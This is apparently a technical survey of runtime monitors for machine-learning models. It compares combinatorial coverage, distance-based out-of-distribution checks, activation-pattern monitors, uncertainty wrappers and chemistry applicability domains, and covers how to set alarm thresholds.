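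In one experiment, Asudeh and colleagues removed the training points around a cat's ear in a picture, then trained a decision tree to classify points as cat or background. The tree missed less than 5% of the cat's points overall but 54% of those in the removed patch, because it connected the outline on either side and cut off the ear. In another experiment, they removed a hilly area from data on Danish roads. A model that predicted altitude had a mean squared error of 714.8 there and close to zero overall. Restoring the data largely fixed both models.

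They chose both gaps so that guessing from the surroundings would fail, and they acknowledge that a gap well inside the cat's body might have done no harm. The experiments show that a gap can cause errors, but not how often it does.

Asudeh and colleagues also divided the feature space into a grid and counted the examples in each cell, which is closer to combinatorial coverage. Whatever the number of bins, the grid method classified more than 58% of the points outside the radius as covered. Because they judged the grid against the radius, this result only shows how much the two definitions differ.

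DataEval bases its coverage function on this paper but applies it to a network's internal features. By default, the function measures each image's distance to its 20th-nearest neighbour and flags the 1% with the largest distances, however thoroughly the dataset was collected. It checks datasets before deployment. If an engineer kept its cut-off distance as a threshold for live inputs, the result would be an ordinary nearest-neighbour monitor that accepts about 99% of familiar images.

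### Stored patterns of neuron activity

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, introduced the monitor mentioned earlier that compares patterns of zero and non-zero neurons. They designed it for deployed networks from the start. For each class, it stores the patterns that correctly classified training images produce in a late layer. It warns if a new image's pattern differs in more than γ neurons from every stored pattern for the predicted class.

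With γ = 0, this is coverage with the largest possible t. Each neuron is an on-off factor, and the monitor checks whether the complete combination has occurred before. In a network for handwritten digits, the monitored layer had 40 neurons, which gives about a trillion possible patterns. The tolerance γ is the largest Hamming distance at which a pattern still matches a stored one. Each stored pattern matches 41 patterns, including itself, with γ = 1, and 821 with γ = 2.

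The network misclassified 119 of 10,000 test images. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| γ | Warnings | Warnings on misclassified images | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Greater tolerance made each warning more likely to be right, but the monitor then missed most errors. Cheng and colleagues recommend raising γ on labelled validation data until a warning is likely to mean an error. They highlight the result for γ = 2, where the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images. That may suit a system whose operators would ignore frequent warnings, but a monitor that misses 84% of errors can't be the main protection in a safety-critical system.

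The tolerance also brings back the dilution that affects Hamming distance. By the limit worked out earlier, if a pattern differs from a stored one in two of 40 neurons, up to 77 of its 780 pairs of neuron states may never have occurred in the stored patterns.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a network for German traffic signs, monitoring only the stop sign. With γ = 3, 54.54% of warnings were for misclassified images. This figure is very uncertain because the reported percentages fit 240 images and 11 warnings, six of which were for errors. The data structure that stored the patterns could handle only about 200 neurons in practice. For the traffic signs, they monitored only the quarter of the layer's 84 neurons that most influenced the output.

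Later versions store more detail. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of several intervals its value falls in. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that Hamming distance then no longer has a physical meaning. Suppose the codes for four intervals, from lowest to highest, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Moving from the second interval to the third changes two bits, but the larger move from the first to the third changes only one. Their tutorial also describes storing patterns more simply, as plain arrays that a graphics processor can search in parallel.

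Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, store ranges of values instead of on-off patterns. They cluster each class's training examples and draw a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron. For the pump, the two boxes would run from 1 to 2 and from 5.5 to 9 on both features. The boxes would exclude (4.5, 1), (9, 1) and (4, 4), as well as the harmless (5.5, 4.8). They would include (9, 5.5), a corner of the larger box that is 2.7 from any training reading.

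Wu and colleagues measure such empty corners with a coverage score. They divide one large box around all the data into equal cells and calculate the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, for a coverage of 0.28. A low value means the boxes fit the data tightly, so this "coverage" measures the monitor's precision and reveals little about gaps in the training data. They also draw boxes around examples that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes for correct predictions, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds, and otherwise rejects it.

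In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues combined such clusters with a statistical range for each neuron. Their monitor finds the clusters closest to a new input and counts how many neurons have values within the range that holds about 95% of a cluster's training values. At the same 90% acceptance rate as the tests above, it caught 21.7% of misclassified photographs, compared with 10.8% for an earlier version without clusters and 24.2% for plain Mahalanobis distance. Across 11 kinds of misclassified image, including noisy, blurred and rotated ones, the merged monitor caught more in five and Mahalanobis distance in six. Merging therefore improved on separate ranges for each neuron but did no better overall than Mahalanobis distance, which already accounts for correlation.

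### Interactions among learned features

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) counts t-way interactions among features that a network has learned, to judge whether a set of test images is varied enough. The network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from that list. Training pushes each number towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

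The calculation has five steps:

1. A separate detector discards OOD images.
2. The autoencoder turns each remaining image into a list of numbers, and the method ignores any number that hardly varies between images.
3. The method treats the list as a vector and discards the image if the vector's length is outside the range expected for 99.99% of the distribution.
4. It divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability.
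5. It counts the t-way interactions among these intervals and divides by the number that are possible.

The third step is a distance check, since a vector's length here is roughly its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. In a small example with white shapes on a black background, the detector discards one of four test images because it is completely black. The autoencoder has five useful dimensions, each divided into four intervals. The other three images cover 11 of these 20 intervals, so one-way coverage is 55%.

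Discarding strange images makes sense for a test set because random noise could otherwise fill many intervals and make the tests look thorough. But a monitor's operator most needs to know about these images, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm for each rejected image and then calculate the uncovered share of the images that pass. Dola and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

In tests, adding variety to the data usually raised coverage more than adding quantity did. Adding about 12,000 images with a new size of shape raised median three-way coverage from 61% to 71%, while adding some 221,000 images without a new size raised it only to 63%. Over all the features, variety had the larger effect in 585 of 750 comparisons. Orientation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. These results are good evidence that the learned features reflect real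 ones, at least for simple artificial images.

The evidence on errors is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images in a test set. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall from one set to the next. That made a correlation close to 1 nearly inevitable.

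Speed could also be an obstacle in deployment. For 10,000 small colour photographs, the OOD detector took 10,968 seconds, or over a second per image, which is too slow for live video. One of the autoencoders took 28 seconds, and counting the interactions took 30. A faster detector reduced the total time to 893 seconds, or about 0.09 seconds per image, on hardware that was already several years old.

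### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy is also a way to evaluate test sets. As Dola and colleagues describe it, one version scores each test input by the distance between its neuron activations and those of the training data. Another version estimates how likely the activations are, and a later one uses Mahalanobis distance. The method then divides the range of scores into intervals and reports the share of intervals that contain at least one test input.

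The four readings in the original pump table had distances of 0.71, 2.5, 0.7 and 5.7. They fall in three of six intervals of width 1, so their surprise coverage is 50%. Replacing (1.5, 1.5) with a reading at a distance of 3.5 would raise it to 67%, because (5.5, 4.8) would still occupy the lowest interval. A tester would welcome the change because the new set includes a wider range of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

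This percentage is of little use for monitoring, because a window with inputs in every interval might be a healthy mixture or the start of serious drift. The intervals also don't record direction, so two readings at a distance of 2.5 fall in the same interval even if one has too much vibration and the other too little. Only the unbinned score, which is an ordinary distance score, is useful for checking a single input.

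Dola and colleagues compared surprise coverage with their own measure by adding batches of artificially altered images to existing test sets. Their measure rose by at least 1% in 20 of 25 cases, and distance-based surprise coverage did so in 17. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

### What an alarm can still explain

The merged measures give up some or all of combinatorial coverage's ability to name what is missing.

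| Measure | Main purpose | What it can tell an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage after metric learning | Anticipating errors | Which mixtures of features form a new combination |
| Radius coverage | Auditing datasets and warning about new inputs | Approximate ranges of the original features, if there are only a few |
| Activation patterns and boxes | Monitoring deployed networks | Which neurons behave unusually |
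| Input distribution coverage | Judging test sets | Which learned features form a new combination |
| Surprise coverage | Judging test sets | How far an input is from the training data |

Radius coverage is easiest to interpret when it works on the original features. Asudeh and colleagues fit a decision tree to their covered and uncovered points. The tree describes each gap as a combination of ranges, such as one feature between 0.46 and 0.58 and another between 0.12 and 0.18, which an operator who knows what the features mean can understand. The description is only approximate, because the real gaps have curved edges.

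With input distribution coverage, a monitor could show an operator a picture of the new combination instead of a name. The autoencoder can turn a list of numbers back into an image, and Dola and colleagues used this to generate test images for intervals that their small example had missed. The picture might look wrong, though, because the autoencoder never saw that combination in training.

In return, learned features may reveal an unrecorded condition, like the smoke in the earlier example. DataEval's *Coverage* describes a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches, a gap that a metadata check would probably miss. DataEval's coverage function flags such pictures but does not identify the reason, so somebody still has to look at them and notice the beach.

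## Which monitoring designs run the two checks side by side?

A monitor can also run a coverage check and a distance check separately and combine only their pass-or-fail results. An operator can then see which check failed, and the coverage check can still identify the missing combination. However, nobody appears to have tested a monitor that runs t-way coverage alongside a distance score. The closest designs replace one or both with a similar check.

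| Design | In place of coverage | In place of distance | How the verdicts combine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note, assess and guide loop | t-way coverage itself | Nothing | Only one check | Proposal |
| Coverage audit, then drift monitor | Share of inputs from rare or unseen conditions, before deployment | Drift test, after deployment | They stay separate | Proposal |
| Aircraft landing monitors | Declared limits on position and angle | Usual range of four image properties | Reject if any check fails | Built and tested on stored images |
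| Uncertainty wrapper | Error rate under the current conditions | Fixed limits, or similarity to development data | One probability of error | Built and tested, at least once without the second check |
| Applicability domain of a toxicity model | Unfamiliar fragments and out-of-range values | Similarity to training molecules | Reject if any check fails, or one index | In regular use |

### Proposals from combinatorial testing

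In their May 2025 paper, Lanus and Freeman fit coverage into the metacognitive loop, a 2008 architecture for systems that check their own performance. The loop has three phases. In the note phase, the system compares its observations with a set of expectations and treats any mismatch as an anomaly. In the assess phase, it estimates how serious the anomaly is and searches for a cause. In the guide phase, it recommends a response and then checks whether performance recovers.

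Coverage would mainly serve the note phase. The interactions in the training data determine what the system expects, so an image of snow in the evening is an anomaly if no training image combined the two. Lanus and Freeman think this phase also needs measures of frequency, which they describe as preliminary. For the assess phase, they suggest borrowing methods that software testers use to find the combination behind a fault. For example, if two interactions always appear together in failing tests, a tester can generate new tests that contain only one of them. As far as they knew, nobody had applied such methods to AI systems.

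They also suggest shortening the monitor's list of factors by using the experiments described earlier, which withhold interactions from the training data. For an aircraft detector, image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected its precision (the share of detections that were right) and its recall (the share of aircraft it found). Season affected only recall. The camera's angle had no significant effect on either, so a monitor for that detector could perhaps leave it out.

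Neither this paper nor the 2024 slides by Lanus and colleagues add a distance measure. The slides propose using coverage to decide whether to keep the current model, switch to a better-covered one or alert a human. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) present coverage as useful throughout a machine-learning system's life, again as a test and evaluation method.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (April 2026) may be the earliest explicit proposal to pair coverage with a check for distribution shift. The paper suggests measuring coverage before deployment and running shift tests afterwards. Blind-spot mass is the share of deployment inputs that will come from conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The method builds on Good–Turing estimation, which uses rare observations to estimate how much remains unseen. In its simplest form, if 300 of 10,000 examples show a combination that occurs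 only once, the next input has about a 3% chance of showing a new combination.

The shift test and the coverage estimate detect different problems. A stream can match the training distribution perfectly and still contain many rare conditions that the training set barely covers. A shift test would then correctly show no change, although many inputs would be poorly supported. The coverage estimate is reliable only if future inputs resemble the sample used to compute it, and a shift test can show when they no longer do. But this design doesn't measure coverage for individual live inputs, so the coverage estimate can't be used to flag a particular one.

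### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

The most complete tested design protects a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, from April 2026, processes each image in four steps:

1. An ODD monitor takes the aircraft's position and orientation from other sensors. It rejects the image if any of six values is outside its declared limits, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
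2. An OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The network looks for the runway.
4. A model-scope monitor uses boxes of neuron values, like those of Wu and colleagues, and rejects any detection that falls outside the boxes for correct detections in training.

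An image has to pass every check, so the order of the checks doesn't affect the verdict. This order only saves computation, because the first two monitors can reject an image before the network runs.

The first experiment used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of them. The table converts the reported results into shares of images and errors.

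| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Model-scope | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 35% | 37% | 21% |
| ODD and model-scope | 28% | 37% | 27% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

The ODD and OOD monitors together performed almost exactly like two monitors rejecting the same numbers of images independently and at random, which would together have rejected about 36% of the images and caught about 36% of the errors. About 20% of all images contained an error, and so did 21% of those that the pair rejected. The paper concludes that its monitors complement each other because the combined monitors caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone, but that doesn't follow for the ODD and OOD monitors. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance.

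This is a slightly harsh way to judge an ODD monitor, because its purpose is to enforce declared limits. An operator may want to reject an image from outside the permitted approach even if the network finds the runway. Still, the three monitors together rejected 31% of the images as false alarms, and the paper concludes that such losses of availability are too high for safety-critical use.

The second experiment altered the same images with fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The network's error rate rose to between 24% and 82%. The ODD monitor played no role because the changes did not affect the aircraft's recorded position. The OOD monitor rejected every image with medium or strong noise, so it caught every error on those images. But with medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected only 19% of the images, about the same share as for clean ones, although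 the error rate had nearly doubled to 39%.

In strong fog, the OOD monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of all the foggy ones. Those rejections count as false alarms in the results, but the declared ODD allows only clear daylight, so the foggy images were outside it. The ODD monitor couldn't enforce that rule because the dataset had no record of the weather, so the OOD monitor in effect enforced it instead.

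### How close the landing monitors come to coverage and distance

The ODD monitor resembles one-way coverage with a single wide bin for each factor. It accepts any combination of position and angles as long as each value is within its declared limits. It compares the input with those limits instead of the training data. Only 64% of the 12,212 original training images were within the limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

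A real coverage check could use the same six sensor readings. The readings form 15 pairs, and dividing each reading into five bins would give 375 two-way interactions, few enough to check against the 6,410 images in the final training set. This check would be easy to add to the published design, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would catch more errors.

The OOD monitor is also simpler than the distance measures described earlier. It checks each image property separately, so it misses unusual combinations. The paper uses this simple version to illustrate the principle and notes that multidimensional methods exist. The paper classifies nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on a network's internal features as model-scope monitors, because an odd value there may reflect either an odd input or a fault in the model. The third monitor is therefore the closest to a distance score,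 and it also performed best on unaltered images.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a program that surrounds a model and estimates the probability that the model's latest output is wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced the idea in 2019. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and may use information that the model never receives, such as a weather report.

The first part of a wrapper estimates errors under known conditions. A decision tree divides the inputs by factors such as rain or darkness, and each final branch, or leaf, stores an error rate measured on separate calibration data, with a safety margin for small samples. If a leaf holds 200 examples and the model got all of them right, the standard binomial upper bound on the error rate at 99% confidence is still 2.3%. With 50 examples, the bound is 8.8%.

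The second part estimates the probability that the input is outside the model's intended scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign model that checks the vehicle's GPS position against the region where the model is meant to work. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) mentions another option, calculating how similar the current data is to the development data. With that option, a wrapper pairs a check on conditions with a distance check.

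A wrapper needs a rule for combining the two estimates. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) assumes the worst, namely that a model always fails outside its scope, since nobody can test it on everything that might lie there. If q is the error rate for the current conditions and s is the probability of being out of scope, the overall probability of error is then

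u = s + (1 − s) × q

For example, if the leaf for rain at night has an error rate q of 4% and the chance of being out of scope is 10%, the result u is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%. If the scope check gives only a yes or no, u equals q when the input is in scope and 1 when it is not. The probability of leaving the scope can also grow with time. The same paper describes a detector for German stop signs, whose vehicle may cross into France or encounter a redesigned sign. It estimates this risk from the fleet's past locations and the rate at which signs have changed.

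Unlike coverage, the tree records how often the model fails under each set of conditions, and in that sense it describes the operating envelope directly. But a tree assigns every input to some leaf, even if the calibration data never contained its combination of conditions. If the tree splits only on rain, and every rainy calibration image was taken by day, a rainy night gets the error rate for rainy days. The uncovered share would be a natural extra input to the scope check and would not require changing the rest of the wrapper.

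Published applications were all in the automotive domain until Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, tried wrappers on models that identify cell types in blood. They split samples from 100 healthy donors, each with about 65,000 measurements, into 33 for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. For the model that identifies lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the actual outcome fell from 0.00311 to 0.00286 when the wrapper also used the model's answer.

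Some of Jöckel and colleagues' wrappers also used a measure of how densely a cell's measurements were surrounded by those of other cells from the same blood sample. This measure is related to distance, but it compares the cell with its own sample instead of the training data, so a sample that was unusual as a whole could still look normal. They did not build the scope check because all their samples came from the intended setting. They suggest basing it on the usual range of the measurements, the patient's age and sex, or an OOD detector. The study therefore supports the error estimates for known conditions but provides no evidence about combining those estimates with a scope check.

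### Applicability domains in chemistry

Toxicologists have paired similar checks for much longer. They use models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure, and they call the range of chemicals for which a model is reliable its applicability domain. EU rules on industrial chemicals require users to evaluate this domain. *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity* (2010) describes software that compared a new chemical's features or fragments with those of the whole training set and displayed the six most similar training chemicals.

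VEGA, a free platform with more than 100 such models, combines several checks in one index. Danieli, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *The VEGA Tool to Check the Applicability Domain Gives Greater Confidence*, describe these main components:

- the new molecule's similarity to the two or three closest training molecules
- whether its numerical features are within the training range
- whether it contains rare or unknown fragments
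- how accurately the model predicts the similar molecules
- whether the new prediction agrees with the measured values for those molecules

The first component is a distance measure, and the next two resemble coverage. The last two use labels, but only those of training molecules, so VEGA can compute them when it makes a prediction. The index runs from 0 to 1, and VEGA generally rates values above 0.85 as high and values below 0.75 as low. VEGA reports the components along with the index, so a user can see which ones lowered it.

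Danieli and colleagues give an example in which the similarity and fragment checks disagreed. For the industrial chemical diethylnitrosamine, the three most similar training molecules had similarities between 0.76 and 0.80, which VEGA considered high enough to use. But none of them contained the nitrosamine group, and the fragment check gave a score of only 0.4. The model's prediction of how readily the chemical escapes from water into air also disagreed with the measured values for the similar molecules. The overall index was 0.309, and the prediction was wrong by a factor of about three. The herbicide trifluralin had an index of 1, and its predicted highest harmless dose was 221 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, compared with a measured 154.

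Danieli and colleagues also tested the index on chemicals that were not in the training sets. Almost all the models that sort chemicals into classes were most accurate for chemicals with a high index. For models of environmental properties and of how chemicals behave in fish, predictions within the domain explained 76 to 96% of the variation, and predictions outside it were worse. Some other models had fewer than ten test chemicals, too few to support any conclusion.

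Such an index can also improve results just by excluding many chemicals. In *Comparison of seven in silico tools for evaluating of daphnia and fish*, VEGA performed best on toxicity to water fleas but also left the most chemicals outside its domain or without a prediction. The European Chemicals Agency has used VEGA to screen substances, and the platform remains in use. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*, from 2026, accepts predictions with an index of at least 0.70, including some that VEGA would generally rate as having low reliability.

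### The closest tested pair

*A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data* (Ay-Albrecht, Todorov and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to directly testing coverage alongside distance. Its model predicts whether a chemical acts on thyroid hormone receptors. The coverage check breaks a new molecule into fragments, each made up of an atom and its immediate neighbours, and requires every fragment to occur in the training set. The distance check requires the molecule to be close to at least one training molecule, with a stricter limit where training molecules lie close together. A molecule that fails either check is outside the model's domain.

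On 1,812 new chemicals, the distance check rejected 111 and the fragment check rejected none. The model made 12 errors, all on the 1,701 chemicals that passed both checks, so all 111 rejected predictions were correct. That could easily be chance, since 111 randomly chosen chemicals would have contained less than one error on average.

The fragments may have been too small to reveal anything new. A fragment with a radius of one bond is a bit like an interaction with a low t, in that a training set of more than 3,000 molecules probably contains nearly all the common ones. Ay-Albrecht and colleagues' data split also made new fragments less likely. In each cluster of three or more similar molecules, they used the outermost 80% for training and validation and kept the central ones for the final test.

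A third check was more useful. It looked for up to three similar training molecules and accepted a prediction only if the model had predicted those molecules correctly and their measured values agreed with the new prediction. This check rejected 184 of the remaining chemicals, including seven of the 12 errors, so errors were about five times as common among its rejections as among all the chemicals that reached it. It was partly another distance check, because it rejected 125 of the 184 for having no sufficiently similar training molecule.

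Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for active and inactive chemicals, rose from 92.5% to 96.2% after all three checks, but the higher figure covers only the accepted predictions. The model identified 71 of the 81 active chemicals, and the checks accepted only about 60 of those. Someone screening chemicals for danger would need another kind of test for the other 11 or so.

### What monitoring teams commonly do

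Outside chemistry and aviation, teams usually treat related checks as separate activities. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes three common checks: drift detection, OOD detection and data validation, which looks for missing values, wrong formats and broken rules. A team that uses all three already runs a check on permitted values alongside a distance check, but this is closer to the landing design than to t-way coverage.

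Many teams also use information about the surrounding system, though often ad hoc. Leest and colleagues give the example of an engineer who sets an alert for when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and perhaps records the rule only in a chat message. They also note that failures often affect small subgroups and don't show up in overall figures. A subgroup such as young premium customers is a two-way interaction, but subgroup monitoring usually measures how well the model performs on it, whereas coverage checks test whether the training data contained it.

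In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and sorted what teams monitor into data, model behaviour, infrastructure and responsible use. Tools for drift and model performance were more mature than those for responsible use. In their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues list the properties that teams check in incoming data, including completeness, freshness, consistency, drift and differences between training and live data, but not interaction coverage. They also found that monitoring concentrates on the step from a prepared input to an output, and that none of their 94 sources covers an entire production system. These gaps make it harder to trace an alarm to its cause. Hodge and colleagues regard OOD detection as one part of monitoring for autonomous systems, alongside checks on sensors, context, data flow and the model's outputs.

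Paired designs appear not to have been tested on language models. According to the November 2026 review, monitors for these models mostly check the output for qualities such as relevance, toxicity and faithfulness to source documents, and for AI agents they also check the sequence of steps. The evidence that such monitors work comes mainly from vendors and other sources outside academic journals. For each prompt, a paired monitor would need a list of factors, such as language, subject and type of task, and a numerical representation for measuring distance. It would also need a reference dataset. A company that uses another firm's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it would probably have to compare live prompts with those from its own tests.

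## When should the monitor raise an alarm, and what should follow?

A distance score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. Engineers usually choose a false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs they are willing to flag by mistake, and then find the threshold that produces it. A coverage check needs a similar baseline because, even when the stream hasn't changed, some inputs contain combinations that the training data lacked.

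### A distance threshold from held-out data

To set the threshold, an engineer calculates the distance scores of ordinary examples that played no part in training the model or building the monitor. Training examples won't do, because each one is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. With 1,000 held-out examples and a target of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the 50th-largest held-out score. The general rule uses a p-value:

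p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out examples. The monitor raises an alarm if p is no greater than α, the chosen false alarm rate.

The rule achieves the chosen rate on average over many possible held-out sets, but an engineer has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how much the true rate varies from one set to another. With a 10% target and 100 held-out examples, the true rate has about a one-in-18 chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 examples, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. Lower targets need more data because the typical relative error is about 1/√(nα), where n is the number of held-out examples and α is the target rate. Keeping this error to a tenth takes 2,000 examples for a 5% target and 10,000 for a 1% target.

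Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a monitor that checks 30 camera images per second would raise 18 false alarms a minute. Most alarms may also be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are out of distribution, the monitor catches 80 of them, and its false alarm rate is 5%. It also raises 495 false alarms, so 86% of its alarms are false. A team that reviews inputs in batches can limit this share with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below α.

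To set a threshold for windows of inputs, the engineer can score many held-out windows of the intended size and base the threshold on those scores. Each window should be a run of consecutive inputs, because neighbouring inputs tend to resemble each other. This makes scores vary more between real windows than between random samples of the same size.

### What "Keep your Distance" found

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, set thresholds for windows in another way. They used SafeML, a set of statistical distances between training data and live data that includes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances. Earlier work on SafeML left users to choose the window size and threshold themselves.

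Their test case was a model that classified drivers in a simulator as safe, moderate or dangerous. They chose the window size with power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. The largest sample size it gave was 91. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120 frames, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. That may be too few, because standard power analysis assumes independent samples, and consecutive frames of the same car are far from independent.

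Farhad and colleagues first set the threshold at the distance between misclassified test examples and a sample of the training data, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. At each step, they counted how many bad batches (all 120 predictions wrong) and how many acceptable batches (96 of 120 right) it flagged. For moderate drivers, they found a suitable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. For dangerous drivers, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse. The comparison left out batches in between, such as those with half their predictions wrong, which a real monitor would also have to handle.

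They also found that the measured distance of misclassified examples grew with the number of samples. As with SDCC, a threshold is therefore valid only for the window size at which the engineer set it. Because this threshold comes from the model's errors, it doesn't fix a false alarm rate, so an engineer would still need to try it on ordinary held-out windows.

### How many new combinations are normal?

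An input's state is its full combination of factor values. If the training data contains many rare states, ordinary new inputs will sometimes fall into states that it missed. Good–Turing estimation predicts how often this will happen from the number of states seen exactly once in the training data. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) credits I. J. Good's 1953 work with making this idea central to estimating frequencies.

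A short argument shows why it works. Take the n training rows, add one new input from the same distribution, and shuffle all n + 1 rows. The new input's state is missing from the training data exactly when that state occurs only once among the n + 1 rows. Every row is equally likely to be the new one, so

P(the next input is in a new state) = E[f₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1)

where f₁(n + 1) is the number of states that occur exactly once among n + 1 rows, and E stands for the average over possible samples. *Forking* (2026) gives the same identity for independent draws. The training data has only n rows, so the practical estimate is f₁/n. For thousands of rows, the difference is negligible.

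Using this estimate as an alarm baseline is a suggestion made here, not a published and tested method. Suppose 200 states occur exactly once in 10,000 training rows. About 200/10,000 = 2% of new inputs should then be in new states even without drift. A window of 500 inputs should contain about 500 × 0.02 = 10 of them, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.1. A count of 20 is more than three standard deviations above the baseline, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about 0.3% of windows, so it is a strong signal of change. A count of zero is even less likely, at about 1 in 24,000, and might mean that a sensor is stuck.

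These figures count inputs, and the number of different new states is slightly lower because two inputs may share a state. The Good–Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes as a way to predict how many discoveries further draws will yield, corrects for this. If 100 states occur twice in the training data, the correction lowers the expected number of new states from 10 to about 9.75.

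The same shuffling argument applies to t-way interactions, even though each input contains many of them. A new input has an uncovered interaction exactly when at least one of its interactions appears in no other row. The baseline is therefore the share of training rows with at least one interaction that appears in no other training row.

The baseline is reliable only if its assumptions hold. *NOVA* (2026) notes that standard error bounds for the estimate shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n if the rows are independent draws, but video frames are not independent. If every scene lasts ten frames, hardly any state occurs exactly once, and f₁/n is close to zero however many kinds of scene the data lacks. Counting scenes instead of frames avoids this problem. New states also arrive in bursts, because a window of 500 frames contains only 50 scenes. If each scene has a 2% chance of being new, the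 standard deviation of the number of frames in new states rises from 3.1 to about 10, so twenty such frames would no longer be unusual.

Training data may also differ from ordinary use from the start, for instance if developers deliberately collected rare conditions. A simple check is to count new states in held-out data from normal operation. *Forking* made a similar comparison on text, counting on about 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) and testing on another 49 million. A Good–Turing estimate closely tracked how novelty depended on frequency but underestimated the overall level of novelty. A monitor whose baseline is too low would raise too many alarms.

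### Blind-spot mass and its 95%

*Blind-Spot Mass* extends this estimate from unseen states to rare ones. If P(x) is the probability of state x in deployment and N(x) is its number of training examples, the blind-spot mass at threshold τ is

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states with N(x) < τ

At τ = 1, this is the chance that the next input is in a new state. The paper reports B(5) = 0.949 both for 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. It presents the match between such different fields as evidence that most deployment inputs come from poorly supported states.

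The match is weak evidence for that. The paper calculates its results from raw frequencies, using N(x)/n for P(x), rather than from the Good–Turing estimate in its title. A state with no examples then has probability zero, so B(1) is always zero, no matter which states are missing from the data. B(5) is the share of the sample in states with fewer than five examples, which for the hospital data is 261 of the 275 admissions.

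Small samples and finely divided states make such a result almost inevitable. The hospital states are the first four characters of a diagnosis code, and a code counts as supported only if it appears in at least five of the 275 admissions, or 1.8%. For the wearable data, the 95% figure comes from states that combine the activity with finely divided tilt and intensity of movement. If the states were the 12 activities alone, each would have about 140 recordings on average. The 95% therefore mainly reflects how finely the authors divided two small datasets, and is weak evidence about deployed models in general. The definition is still useful for comparing datasets that are divided into states in the same way.

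### Two checks, more false alarms

Suppose the coverage check and the distance check each flag 5% of ordinary inputs, and their false alarms are independent. If either check can raise an alarm, the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If both must agree, it is 0.05² = 0.25%. On 100,000 ordinary inputs, the first rule would raise 9,750 false alarms and the second 250. But requiring agreement would miss every case that only one check can catch, such as the pump reading (4.5, 1), and those cases are the reason for running two checks.

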